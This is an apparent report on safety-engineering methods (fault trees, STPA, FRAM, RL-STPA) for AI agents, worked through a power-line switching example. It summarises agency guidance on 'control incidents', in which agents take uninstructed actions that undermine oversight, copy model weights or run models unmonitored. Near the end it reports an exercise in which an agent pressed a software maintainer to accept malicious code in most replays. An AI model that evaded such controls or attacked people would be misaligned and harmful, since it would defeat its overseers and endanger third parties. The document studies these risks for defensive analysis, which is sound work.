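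Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, tried a version of this on an assistive robot with five people. The group found hazards missing from the usual lists, including the erosion of the user's confidence, and thought they would have missed some hazards without the guidewords. But there was no comparison group, and the participants ran out of time before trying every guideword. The workshop is evidence that existing lists have gaps and that guidewords can fill some of them. HAZOP can also miss hazards that arise when everything works as intended, because it is a search for departures from what the designers intended.

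*AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2025) describes a way to search directly for unforeseen scenarios. AIC stands for appreciation, influence and control. Designers vary the type and direction of the interactions between an autonomous system and its surroundings to produce a list of scenarios, from which they can write further safety requirements. The method may well help designers imagine more scenarios, but the list is still limited to those they imagine with its help.

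Each reply improves the list of hazards, but none provides a test for when the list is complete. The objection therefore holds against an unqualified claim that a system is safe, but not against the narrower claim that a given model contains no chain leading to the listed hazards.

### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate advanced AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the category of an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

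A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

The definition therefore names an event and restricts it by both its cause and its effect. The effect, a compromised control, comes closest to describing a state. The cause largely determines which events count, and *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, calls "uninstructed" the critical qualifier. Suppose two agents each leave an office with its records gone and no usable copy. One obeyed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in an email (prompt injection). The other wiped the records on its own initiative to free up space, against the office's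 policy. Both offices are in the same hazardous state, but only the second case is a control incident, because the agencies count the first agent's action as instructed.

The switching example falls outside the category. When the agent energises a line with the crew on it, the record reads "off" and the agent's instructions allow the action.

This makes the category a poor starting point for backward tracing, but the agencies wrote it for incident response, where the cause matters. According to Eurasia Review, different causes may call for different investigations even when the results look alike. Investigators look for an attacker after a prompt injection, but after a control incident they need to know whether similar agents might do the same.

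An analyst can still get hazards from the practices by removing the cause and keeping the state it would lead to. The agencies tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model unmonitored. The corresponding hazard is "a copy of the model is running where nobody monitors it", whoever put it there. The agencies also advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, so "the network settings prevent it" is a weak reason to stop tracing backward.

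The TechRadar writer objects that the definition excludes prompt injection and that the document is not addressed to the outsiders whom agents harm. By his count, about half of the recent incidents at AI laboratories reached an outside party. The second objection is only partly fair, since one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report with a broader scope than the definition, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

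### Hazards in safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases, but researchers disagree about which hazards they must address. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares several proposals. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues include a wider range of hazards, such as a model's ability to help someone make weapons. A narrow definition leaves out harms such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users.

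Feakins and colleagues use goal misspecification, in which developers give a system a goal that differs from what they want, to illustrate the problem. They ask who decides when this becomes a hazardous event, and whether it does so only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage or only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming.

Part of the puzzle comes from using "hazard" for several things. In this report, the threshold of damage is part of the loss, and the misspecified goal is a cause. The hazard is the state between them, and it depends on what the system controls. For an agent that manages a power grid, the hazard might be a city without electricity in winter. Feakins and colleagues define a hazard more loosely, as a "potential source of harm", which includes causes as well as states.

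Their own example of a safety case treats a model's capabilities concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a hazardous event. They say developers cannot completely design out these capabilities, because they come from the enormous amount of text the model trains on. If so, the capability is like an aircraft being in flight, which is part of the system's normal operation. A more useful hazard to trace backward would be "an unauthorised person has working instructions for such a weapon".

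Clearer terms do not determine who chooses which losses to consider. Leveson and Thomas leave that choice to the stakeholders, which is workable for a ferry or a chemical plant. It is harder for a general-purpose model, because its stakeholders could include almost anyone, including many people who will never have used it.

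## Event chains, and causes that are not events

Once analysts have chosen a hazard, they need a way to write down what could cause it. If the system has too many states to list, they often draw a fault tree.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the top event, which is the hazard or some other unwanted outcome. Below it, the analyst writes its immediate causes, joins them with a gate, and breaks down each cause in the same way. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough to produce the event above, while an AND gate means all of them must occur. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

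Stamatelatos and colleagues insist on tracing causes in small steps. Suppose a signal passes through a device D on its way to a device E, and the top event is "no signal to E". The immediate cause is "no output from D". Writing "no input to D" instead would miss the case where D receives its input but fails to pass it on. Another of their rules, "No Miracles", forbids the analyst to count on a lucky breakdown. In the switching example, the analyst cannot assume that the agent will crash just before it energises an occupied line.

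In that example, the top event is a live line with the crew on it. Either the crew steps onto a line that is already live, or the line becomes live under the crew. The tree needs five basic events:

- L: the crew steps onto a live line, against its rule
- C: the crew is on the line, having entered while it was dead
- R: the agent restores the current
- N: the record reads "off" because the crew has not reported
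- X: the agent disregards a record that reads "on", against its rule

With a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, the top event T is:

T = L + C · R · (N + X)

Multiplying out the brackets gives:

T = L + C · R · N + C · R · X

Each of the three terms is a minimal cut set, meaning a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event, but not if any one of them is missing.

| Minimal cut set | What happens | Who breaks a rule |
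|---|---|---|
| L | the crew climbs a live line | the crew |
| C, R, N | the agent trusts a record that is out of date | nobody |
| C, R, X | the agent ignores a correct warning | the agent |

Stamatelatos and colleagues advise designers to look first at cut sets with only one event, such as L, because that event alone can cause the hazard. The earlier backward search covered only cases where everyone followed the rules, so it found only chains that belong to the second row. There are infinitely many such chains because the crew can come and go any number of times before the trouble starts. The tree covers them all in one line.

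### Order and the missing report

This short form leaves out the order of events. Suppose the agent isolates the line, restores the current, and isolates the line again, and the crew then enters without reporting. C, R and N have all occurred, yet the line is dead. If the agent restores the current after the crew enters, the same three events produce the hazard. An ordinary AND gate does not distinguish the two cases.

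Fault trees use the PRIORITY AND gate for failures that happen only when events occur in a stated order. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate it with a machine that has a spare unit and a switch to bring the spare into use. The machine fails if the switch breaks before the main unit does, because the spare can't be brought into use, but it keeps working if the switch breaks after the spare has taken over.

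The missing report is harder to handle because an absence doesn't occur at a particular moment. If the analyst writes N as "the crew never reports", the tree leaves out a crew that reports everything except its return from lunch, and a crew whose report arrives a minute after the current comes on. The analyst has to work out that N should be "no report arrives between the crew's latest entry and the agent's command". In the state trace, the record is one of the variables, so an analyst who reaches (dead, on, off) can see that the record is wrong without knowing how many reports came before.

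### The case against event chains

*Engineering a Safer World* argues against explaining accidents as chains of events, partly because the choice of the first event is subjective, since an investigator can always add an earlier one. It supports this with the history of the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor gave way and took control cables with it, but the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and set out to stop handlers from forcing it. This account was not false, but it conveniently began with the handler, even though the door could look properly closed from outside when it was not. The American aviation regulator ordered changes that removed the hazard only after a door opened on another DC-10 near Paris in March 1974 and 346 people died.

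The book also claims that the links between events are subjective. In 1995, an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer, where it stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned toward mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but the book lists seven explanations for the link between the request and the typing, each pointing to a different remedy. They include the pilot's haste, a chart that labelled Rozo "R" when the computer did not, training that never mentioned duplicate names, and the lack of an international standard.

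These explanations are compatible, and the book says investigators should collect them all. A backward search similarly collects every predecessor of a state, but it would find the mislabelled chart only if the analyst had included the chart in the model.

The most serious claim is that some causes are not events. In the switching example, the agent cannot see the crew. This design flaw does not appear in the chain of events because it is the same in every state. Financial pressure and a culture that discourages reporting bad news also do not occur at any particular moment. According to the book, an investigator who records only events misses most of the opportunities to prevent similar accidents.

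### Texas City and the three levels

Leveson sorts the causes of accidents into three levels. The lowest level, the "what", covers the events that lead directly to the loss. The middle level, the "who" and "how", covers the conditions behind those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who misses a signal. The top level, the "why", covers the weak controls that allow those conditions to arise, including complacency, production pressure and poor maintenance procedures. The events are usually specific to one accident, but the weak controls affect a whole organisation or industry, so Leveson expects the most benefit from correcting the controls.

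The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is a useful test because it had causes at every level. Leveson describes many of them without assigning each to a level. The table below assigns them to levels and shows where each kind would fit in a backward trace.

| Level | Causes at Texas City | Place in a backward trace |
|---|---|---|
| What | a tower overfills, flammable liquid escapes, the vapour explodes | events |
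| Who and how | alarms and level sensors do not work, the control board misinforms the operators, a safety drum is too small, trailers stand close to the unit | values of variables in the state, or conditions around the hazard |
| Why | managers put off maintenance, discourage reports of problems and do not act on audits | reasons why behavioural assumptions are false |

The middle row is easy to handle with a backward trace. If the analyst tracks whether the alarm works, that is part of the state, and a search backward from an overfull tower would soon reach a state in which the tower is filling and the alarm is not working. The trailers are part of the conditions around the hazard, unless the analyst includes the site's layout in the system.

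In the bottom row, "managers discourage reports" undermines the rules the model relies on, such as that technicians repair broken sensors and that operators report faulty alarms. Unlike the other rows, it is not a step from one state to another. At Texas City, the low priority of safety undermined several of these assumptions together. A fault tree that shows their failures as separate basic events could make it seem that the explosion required several unrelated pieces of bad luck.

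Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to look for cut sets in which one cause could produce several of the events. Their example is a set of identical valves that share a manufacturing defect. An engineer can see from a parts list that the valves are identical, but an analyst has to know how the company works to connect a dead alarm with an unanswered audit.

### Feedback loops and diffuse factors

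Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply the criticism to AI. They argue that chaining backward from a failure to a "root cause" captures only linear causality and leaves out feedback loops and diffuse factors such as safety culture, competition between developers and the cost of adding safety features. They object to the demand that every safety researcher show a direct path from their work to a failure it would prevent. Research that makes safety features cheaper may have no such path, even though it could lead many future designers to include them.

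The point about feedback is right for ordinary fault trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues say analysts must keep loops out of them, and describe a spacecraft-style case in which the cooling system needs power and the power system needs cooling. An analyst who kept asking for the cause of each failure would keep returning to the same two failures, so an extended kind of fault tree has a special gate for systems that depend on each other.

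A search through states can handle loops without special treatment. In the switching example, the agent can keep isolating and energising the line forever, but the search still ended after four rounds. The search can also handle a process that reinforces itself, if the state includes the quantity that changes with each repetition. For example, an AI developer might test a model lightly, see no harm, and test the next one even less. The analyst can represent this with a variable for the amount of testing.

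Diffuse factors, such as competition, are a bigger problem. If competition contributed to an accident, it must have acted through something specific, such as a skipped test. An investigator can find that chain after the accident, but an analyst working beforehand can't tell which of a hundred tests somebody will skip, and a safeguard against skipping one of them doesn't cover the other ninety-nine.

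*Unsafe at any AUC* likewise favors a combination of contributing factors over a chain, and describes an AI system in which a design choice caused harm without any part having to malfunction. An American healthcare model used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been concerned about bias. Cost was a proxy for illness, much as the record is a proxy for the crew's position in the switching example. An analyst working backward from "a very ill patient gets no extra care" could have found the problem in one step, but only if the analyst's model of the system tracked illness and cost separately.

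### Drift

A safeguard can also wear away gradually, without any discrete failure. Suppose the crew in the switching example enters as soon as the line is dead and usually reports five minutes later, while the agent waits at least an hour after isolating the line before restoring the current. That leaves a margin of 55 minutes, which nobody has written down. During a busy summer, the crew starts reporting only after setting up its tools, and later only after finishing the first repair, 40 minutes in. Nothing goes wrong, so this becomes normal. Meanwhile, to shorten power cuts, the company lets the agent restore the current after 30 minutes. Nobody has broken a rule, but the current now returns ten minutes before the crew reports.

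This is drift, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related pattern, which she called the "normalization of deviance", behind the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. As *Unsafe at any AUC* explains it, organisations can come to accept a degraded state as normal when it has no immediate visible consequences.

Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher whom *Engineering a Safer World* quotes, thought that people create the conditions for accidents as they respond to the constant demand to produce more and cut costs. "A quite normal variation in somebody's behavior" can then set off an accident. If an extra safeguard had prevented that variation, he argued, another variation would probably have set off the accident later.

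The book applies this to the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas release in 1984 killed at least 2,000 people. The operating manual required the plant to keep the chemical at 5 °C or below, with an alarm at 11 °C. To save money, the plant switched off the refrigeration, usually stored the chemical at nearly 20 °C, and raised the alarm threshold to match. Then a worker washed out some pipes without a safety disk in place, and water leaked into a tank. The book concludes that if someone had inserted the disk, something else would have triggered an accident. Nobody can test that conclusion, but the state of the plant makes it believable. However, someone switched off the refrigeration on a particular day, so that decision was not drift in the strict sense, and an event chain can include it.

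The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to describe how ordinary variations combine. The analyst lists functions, the things people and machines do to get the work done, rather than events. Each function has up to six aspects: the input that starts it, its output, its preconditions, the resources it needs, the time available and whatever controls it. The output of one function can be an input or a precondition of another, so the functions form a network. The analyst then asks how each output normally varies, for instance by coming early or late, and how several variations could reinforce each other, as small, well-timed pushes can build up into a large swing in physical resonance.

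In the switching example, the crew's report updates the record, and a record that reads "off" is a precondition for restoring the current. An analyst using FRAM would look for late reports and early restoration of the current. Each variation is harmless while the other stays small. A state search ends when it finds no new states, but FRAM has no equivalent stopping point, so the analyst has to judge which combinations matter. Researchers have also tried FRAM on an AI deployment.

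Whether a backward search catches drift depends on what the analyst assumed. The earlier search of the switching example included no assumption about when the crew reports, so it found the dangerous chain regardless of the margin at the time. Suppose an analyst watched the crew during a good month and added the rule "after the crew enters, the next event is always a report". With this rule, the search would show that the hazard is unreachable. The crew's habits can later change enough to make the rule false, and the proof on file would then no longer apply.

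### Replies to the criticism

Defenders of event chains can answer that a chain may contain conditions and missing events as well as failures. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, the decisive cause was that nobody had closed the bow doors. *Engineering a Safer World* itself includes this omission in the chain of events. Fault trees can include such causes too. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a "command fault", in which a part works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. The agent commits one when it energises an occupied line. They also provide a gate for conditions, and give the example of a rubber seal that stops being pliable below a critical temperature.

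A backward search through states can find a hazard even when no part has failed. The switching example shows this on a small scale, and Leveson describes a real case, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor when the liquid inside, ethylbenzene, reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. The liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, and a protective device closed the outlet to the flare, the tower where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded. The protective equipment had worked as designed. An analyst searching backward from "pressure too high" could still have found the closed outlet.

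Leveson is less opposed to event chains than some of the criticism of them suggests. She writes that a new accident model has to include the traditional chain of failures and go beyond it. Her method, STPA, is used to look for failures as well as design flaws and poor management decisions.

The objections to a single root cause, a single explanation for each link and an exclusive interest in failures therefore apply to a narrow kind of event chain, not to a search that collects every predecessor of the hazard. The objection about causes that are not events does apply to backward tracing, because such causes determine whether the model's rules are true. At Moerdijk, everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. An analyst who shared the belief would have left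 the reaction out of the model, so the search would not have found it.

Rasmussen's warning that another cause will replace the one removed also matters somewhat less here, because designers who block the last step into a hazard stop every chain in the model, whatever started it. But the block itself can be neglected. Bhopal had several safeguards meant to keep a leak from reaching the town, and on the night of the accident the refrigeration, the gas scrubber and the flare tower were all out of service.

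## Tracing through controllers and what they believe

A backward search of the switching example shows that the agent can restore the current while the crew is on the line, but not why the crew's report was late or why the agent had only a report to go on. Analysts use STPA to answer such questions. They treat an accident as a failure of control, in which whoever or whatever controlled a process let it enter a hazardous state, often by acting on false information.

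### Controllers and process models

A controller is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process and receives information about it. Its commands and other deliberate steps are called control actions, and the information it receives is called feedback. A thermostat's control actions are switching the heating on and off, and its feedback is the thermometer reading.

The process model is what the controller believes about the state of the process. For a person this is a mental model, and for a program it is only a stored value, like the latest temperature in the thermostat's memory. The control algorithm is how the controller chooses actions, whether through a program's code or a person's mixture of training, procedures and experience. The switching agent's process model is the record, and its control algorithm is the rule that it energises a dead line only if the record reads "off".

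A process model can be wrong even though every part works. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. False signals were normal for these sensors, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

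### The first three steps of STPA

Analysts begin STPA by listing losses and hazards. They then draw the control structure, a diagram that places each controller above what it controls. Down arrows represent control actions, and up arrows represent feedback. In the switching example, the electricity company is at the top, the agent and the crew are below it, and the line is at the bottom. The company gives the agent its rules and the crew its procedures. The arrow for the crew's report runs sideways to the agent because neither controls the other.

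Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. Analysts can check for this by asking what information each controller needs to do its job. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. The switching agent has to keep the line dead while anyone is on it, so it needs to know whether anyone is there, but the only information it gets is the crew's report.

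The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are actions, or missing actions, by a controller that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The table applies the four types of unsafe control action to the agent's two commands. The hazard is still a live line with the crew on it.

| Type | Energise | Isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | safe for the crew, because the line stays dead | the crew is on a live line and the agent does not cut the current |
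| Given when unsafe | the agent restores the current while the crew is on the line | safe for the crew, because the line becomes dead |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | the agent restores the current before the last crew member has left | the agent cuts the current only after the crew has gone onto the line |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | does not apply | does not apply |

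The bottom row does not apply because each command takes effect at once and has no duration. If the agent had to hold the switch open continuously, letting go while the crew was on the line would count as stopping too soon. With separate commands, the analyst still catches the same mistake as energising too early.

The two "safe" entries depend on the list of hazards. If the line supplies a hospital, isolating it could endanger patients. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts who find a dangerous action that matches no listed hazard to consider adding a hazard, so this step can also correct the list from the first step.

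The context has to describe the real situation, not the controller's belief about it. A proper entry is "The agent energises the line while the crew is on it" rather than "The agent energises the line because it wrongly believes the crew has left", which includes one cause and might distract the analyst from others. Because STPA is a worst-case method, analysts also keep an unsafe action on the list when a safeguard, such as a padlock on the switch, should make it harmless.

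### From an unsafe action to a late report

The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not work. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe action: the controller breaks down, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. A process model can be wrong because the feedback is incorrect, arrives late, or never arrives, because the controller misreads or ignores it, or because the designers provided none.

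For the agent that restores the current under the crew, one trace runs as follows:

1. The agent energises the line while the crew is on it.
2. It does so because the record reads "off".
3. The record reads "off" because the crew has entered but has not yet reported.
4. The report is late because the company's procedure asks for it "when work begins", and the crew spends its first half hour setting up tools.

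An analyst who stopped at the third line would know that the report was late but not how to prevent the delay. If poor radio reception had caused it, rewriting the procedure would not help. Leveson and Thomas also warn against listing causes such as "report delayed" outside a scenario, because this hides how they combine. For example, a half-hour delay is harmless if the agent always leaves the line dead for at least an hour.

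Analysts also ask how a correct command could go wrong on its way to the process. The agent might send "isolate" while the switch is jammed. If it then assumes the line is dead just because it sent the command, it has a flaw that Leveson and Thomas describe as common where no feedback confirms the result. They also tell analysts to consider a process that responds as if it had received a command when it had not. In the switching example, analysts would ask how the line could be live when nobody has energised it, which could lead them to the household generator that the state search missed.

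### How this differs from a state search

A state search needs a model with every relevant state and event, whereas STPA can start with one controller, one control action and one process. Analysts can therefore start before the design is finished and add detail as designers make decisions. The control structure shows what commands and feedback people and machines can send. It doesn't specify whether anyone will send or obey them, and a computer cannot run it as a simulation.

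STPA also treats a controller's mistake as something to explain. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy and quickly increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. Increasing power on a short runway made sense given what the pilots believed, though it would look like a blunder in a bare list of events.

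Analysts can examine managers and regulators in the same way. In the earlier example of drift, the electricity company shortened the agent's waiting time while the crew's reports were getting later. Shortening it was a control action, and the late reports made that action unsafe. The company may have had figures on the length of power cuts but none on how late the reports arrived, so in its process model the crew still reported promptly. With STPA, an analyst can identify who could have noticed the shrinking margin and what information they lacked.

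*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) extends this to AI systems in government. Dobbe says a controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, the ability to affect the process, the ability to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system used illegitimate inputs, did not represent what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards. Dobbe argues that designers would naturally have identified the hazards if their model had included the human consequences. That is plausible, but Dobbe was analysing the scandal after it happened. The example shows that the four conditions can organise known causes, which is easier than finding causes in advance.

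### Completeness and the formal version of STPA

Unlike a finite state search, STPA doesn't prove that the analyst has found every chain. Even with a complete list of the types of unsafe control action, the analyst can miss contexts or causes. Leveson and Thomas call their four types "provably complete", which is believable because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration.

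Thomas had worked on the contexts five years before the handbook appeared. According to Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, an MIT dissertation, analysts had until then looked for unsafe control actions without a rigorous procedure. The dissertation writes each one as a group of four items:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

SC is the source controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and Co is the context. The type has only two values, "provided" and "not provided". Timing goes into the context or into extra columns. This turns vague entries into more precise ones that an engineer can act on. For example, "a space station's robotic arm captures a vehicle too early" becomes "the arm captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on".

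The analyst takes the variables from the hazards and lists the values each can have, and a program generates every combination. The hazard in the switching example involves two variables, the line (live or dead) and the crew (on or off), so there are four contexts. The record is not among them because it is the agent's belief. With two commands and two types, the program produces 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 candidates. Engineers then cross out those that cannot lead to the hazard, and two remain:

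- (agent, provided, energise, line dead and crew on)
- (agent, not provided, isolate, line live and crew on)

The engineers only have to judge the combinations they are given, not think of new ones. Thomas reports that the systematic procedure led to an addition to STPA. Early uses of the method did not include actions that last too long, which were added to the list in 2011 after the procedure revealed unsafe actions that earlier analyses had missed.

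A program can also derive requirements from the finished table. In simplified notation, for a command a and a context c:

HP(a, c) ⇒ not R(a, c)

HNP(a, c) ⇒ R(a, c)

HP means that giving the command leads to a hazard, HNP that withholding it does, and R that the controller must give it. If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, no requirement can satisfy both lines. Suppose the switching example has a second hazard, a hospital without electricity, and the hospital's backup generator has failed. While the crew is on the dead line, restoring the current endangers them and leaving it off endangers the patients. The program can detect this conflict, but people usually have to resolve it by changing the design.

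Thomas found such conflicts in a case study of a nuclear reactor. Closing one valve contains a leak but also removes some of the reactor's cooling, so backup systems have to take over. The table covered 16 combinations of leaks and backup cooling. In seven of them, all involving a leak and inadequate backup cooling, both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have covered these cases. Existing controllers did not take the backup cooling into account and might close the valve automatically after any rupture. The study used a generalised reactor design, and Thomas left the right response to specialists.

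The guarantee covers only the variables and values that the analyst chose. Thomas points out that "open" and "closed" are not a complete list for a door, because it can also be partly open. Similarly, describing a crew as "on" or "off" the line leaves out the case where two members are on the ground and one is still on the line. The number of combinations also grows as quickly as the number of states in a search. Thomas limits it by starting with broad variables, such as "emergency" instead of separate entries for fire, smoke and toxic gas.

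The dissertation narrows the gap less for causes. A program can use the table to generate the false beliefs that matter, such as "the agent wrongly believes the crew is off the line", and outline scenarios about timing. One of Thomas's outlines is roughly "the train stops, but the door controller does not learn this until X seconds later". In the switching example, the crew would enter X minutes before the record changes. But people still have to work out what could cause the delay, and they have no way to tell when they have thought of everything.

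### When the controller is a trained model

The losses, hazards and unsafe control actions are the same whether the switching agent is a conventional program or a trained model, such as a large language model, because restoring the current while a crew is at work is dangerous either way. Thomas likewise notes that the unsafe actions in controlling train doors are the same for a human operator and for software. The difficulty comes in the last step, when the analyst asks why the controller acted as it did.

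Engineers can read a conventional program's control algorithm. If the rule about the record is a line of code, they can check that the program applies it every time. A trained model's behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers, none of which is the rule. The rule may be a sentence in the instructions given to the model, which the model usually follows. The analyst therefore has to treat "the agent energises only if the record reads 'off'" as a behavioural assumption that needs evidence from tests.

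An analyst also can't reliably read off a trained model's process model. In a conventional agent, the record is the belief, but a trained model takes the record as only one of its inputs and may give more weight to an old message saying that the crew expected to finish by noon. The analyst can inspect what information the model received but can't be sure how the model used it. So in addition to the scenario in which the record was wrong, the analyst needs one in which the record was right and the model acted as if it were wrong.

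Updates are a further problem because a supplier's new trained model may behave differently even though the control structure and written instructions look exactly as before. Engineers can't compare the old and new models line by line, as they can with two versions of a conventional program. An analyst therefore has to reconsider any scenario dismissed because the old model passed a test.

STPA has always included people, even though they, like trained models, have no readable control algorithm and nobody can inspect their mental models directly. Analysts can therefore still use STPA when a controller is a trained model, but they lose some of the precision they had with conventional software.

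### RL-STPA

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns observations directly into actions. A learned policy lacks the separate modules for perception, route planning and motor control that an analyst can draw as a control structure for a traditional drone.

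Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the mission instead of the controller. They train the agent on the whole task but test it separately on each phase. For each phase, they list unsafe control actions under the usual four types. To find loss scenarios, they systematically vary conditions, for example by adding sensor noise, delaying the controls or increasing the wind, and record when the agent fails. They then use the failures to set limits on where the agent may operate, or to change its reward and training before testing it again.

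They demonstrated this on a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. One of the hazards was coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. After 20 million training steps, they tested the drone on three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, where the drone had to get past a tree:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
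| none | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength, and conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with winds up to 4.5 m/s.

That conclusion is too generous by their own definitions. Even in the test with one tree and no wind, the drone sometimes came closer than the minimum separation. On those flights it had entered the hazard, but they counted as successes because it reached the other side. The test was also small. A drone that failed one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

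An analyst using ordinary STPA works backward from an unsafe action to a false belief and then to the feedback behind it. In the demonstration, Senczyszyn and colleagues work backward only as far as the unsafe action, then run the agent forward under many conditions to see when the action occurs. They learn that badly judged manoeuvres are associated with strong wind, but not what in the policy connects the two. They acknowledge that they can find correlations but understand causes only partly, that the tests may miss rare cases, and that a real drone may behave differently from a simulated one. They added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results for future work.

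An analyst could test the switching agent in a similar way, with separate trials for isolating the line, keeping it dead during repairs and restoring the current. Instead of the wind, the analyst would vary the delay before the crew's report, which is a single number that can be raised step by step. But if the agent also reads messages from the crew, the analyst has no comparable scale for everything a crew might write.

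## What it means for an AI agent to be partly predictable

The first trace of the switching example relied on the agent's rule about the record. For a trained model, that rule is only an assumption, so the analyst has to assess the evidence for it and work out what happens to the trace if the rule is false.

### Assumptions with unequal support

A partly predictable agent is an AI agent for which the analyst has good evidence for some behavioural assumptions and poor evidence for others. The natural way to describe it is therefore a list of assumptions, not a single score. Suppose the electricity company has run its switching agent through 2,000 simulated repair jobs. Its list might start like this:

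| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| The agent can do nothing to the line except isolate or energise it. | Strong: the switch accepts no other command. |
| It does not energise while the record reads "on" and every message agrees with the record. | Good: it never did so in the simulated jobs. |
| It does not energise while the record reads "on" but a message says the crew has finished. | Weak: the instructions forbid it, but only three jobs included such a message. |
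| It does not energise while the record reads "on" after the supplier has updated the model. | Very weak: all the tests used the old model. |

The last three rows concern the same command and the same reading of the record, but the situations and the evidence differ. There is therefore no general answer to how predictable this agent is. The company can still see from the list that more testing would help most on jobs with contradictory messages.

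An assumption with weak support may still be true. The agent may handle contradictory messages perfectly, but the company has no good reason yet to risk a life on it. The same is true of the crew's rule about live lines, although working alongside an agent may also change people's habits.

### Chance, variation, opacity and intent

Engineers are used to components that fail at random. A relay might stick once in 100,000 operations whatever the crew is doing, and a second relay will usually cover for it. A trained model's lapses depend much more on what it has just read. In the July 2026 exercise described earlier, the agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The company later replayed the run many times from a point before the attack. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026),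 the model began the attack in 83% of replays, but in 13% when researchers added a warning to its notes that it could harm real people. A second copy of the model would also be a poor backup, since it would often make the same mistake on the same input.

Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so they can respond differently to identical input. Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of replays and did not in the other 17%, although each began from the same transcript. Kumari reports rates between 0 and 13% for three other models under similar conditions in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Variation is harmless if every variant satisfies the assumption. For example, a switching agent could word its log entry differently each time and still always leave an occupied line dead. An agent whose output never varies can still surprise an analyst who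 gives it a message nobody has tried before.

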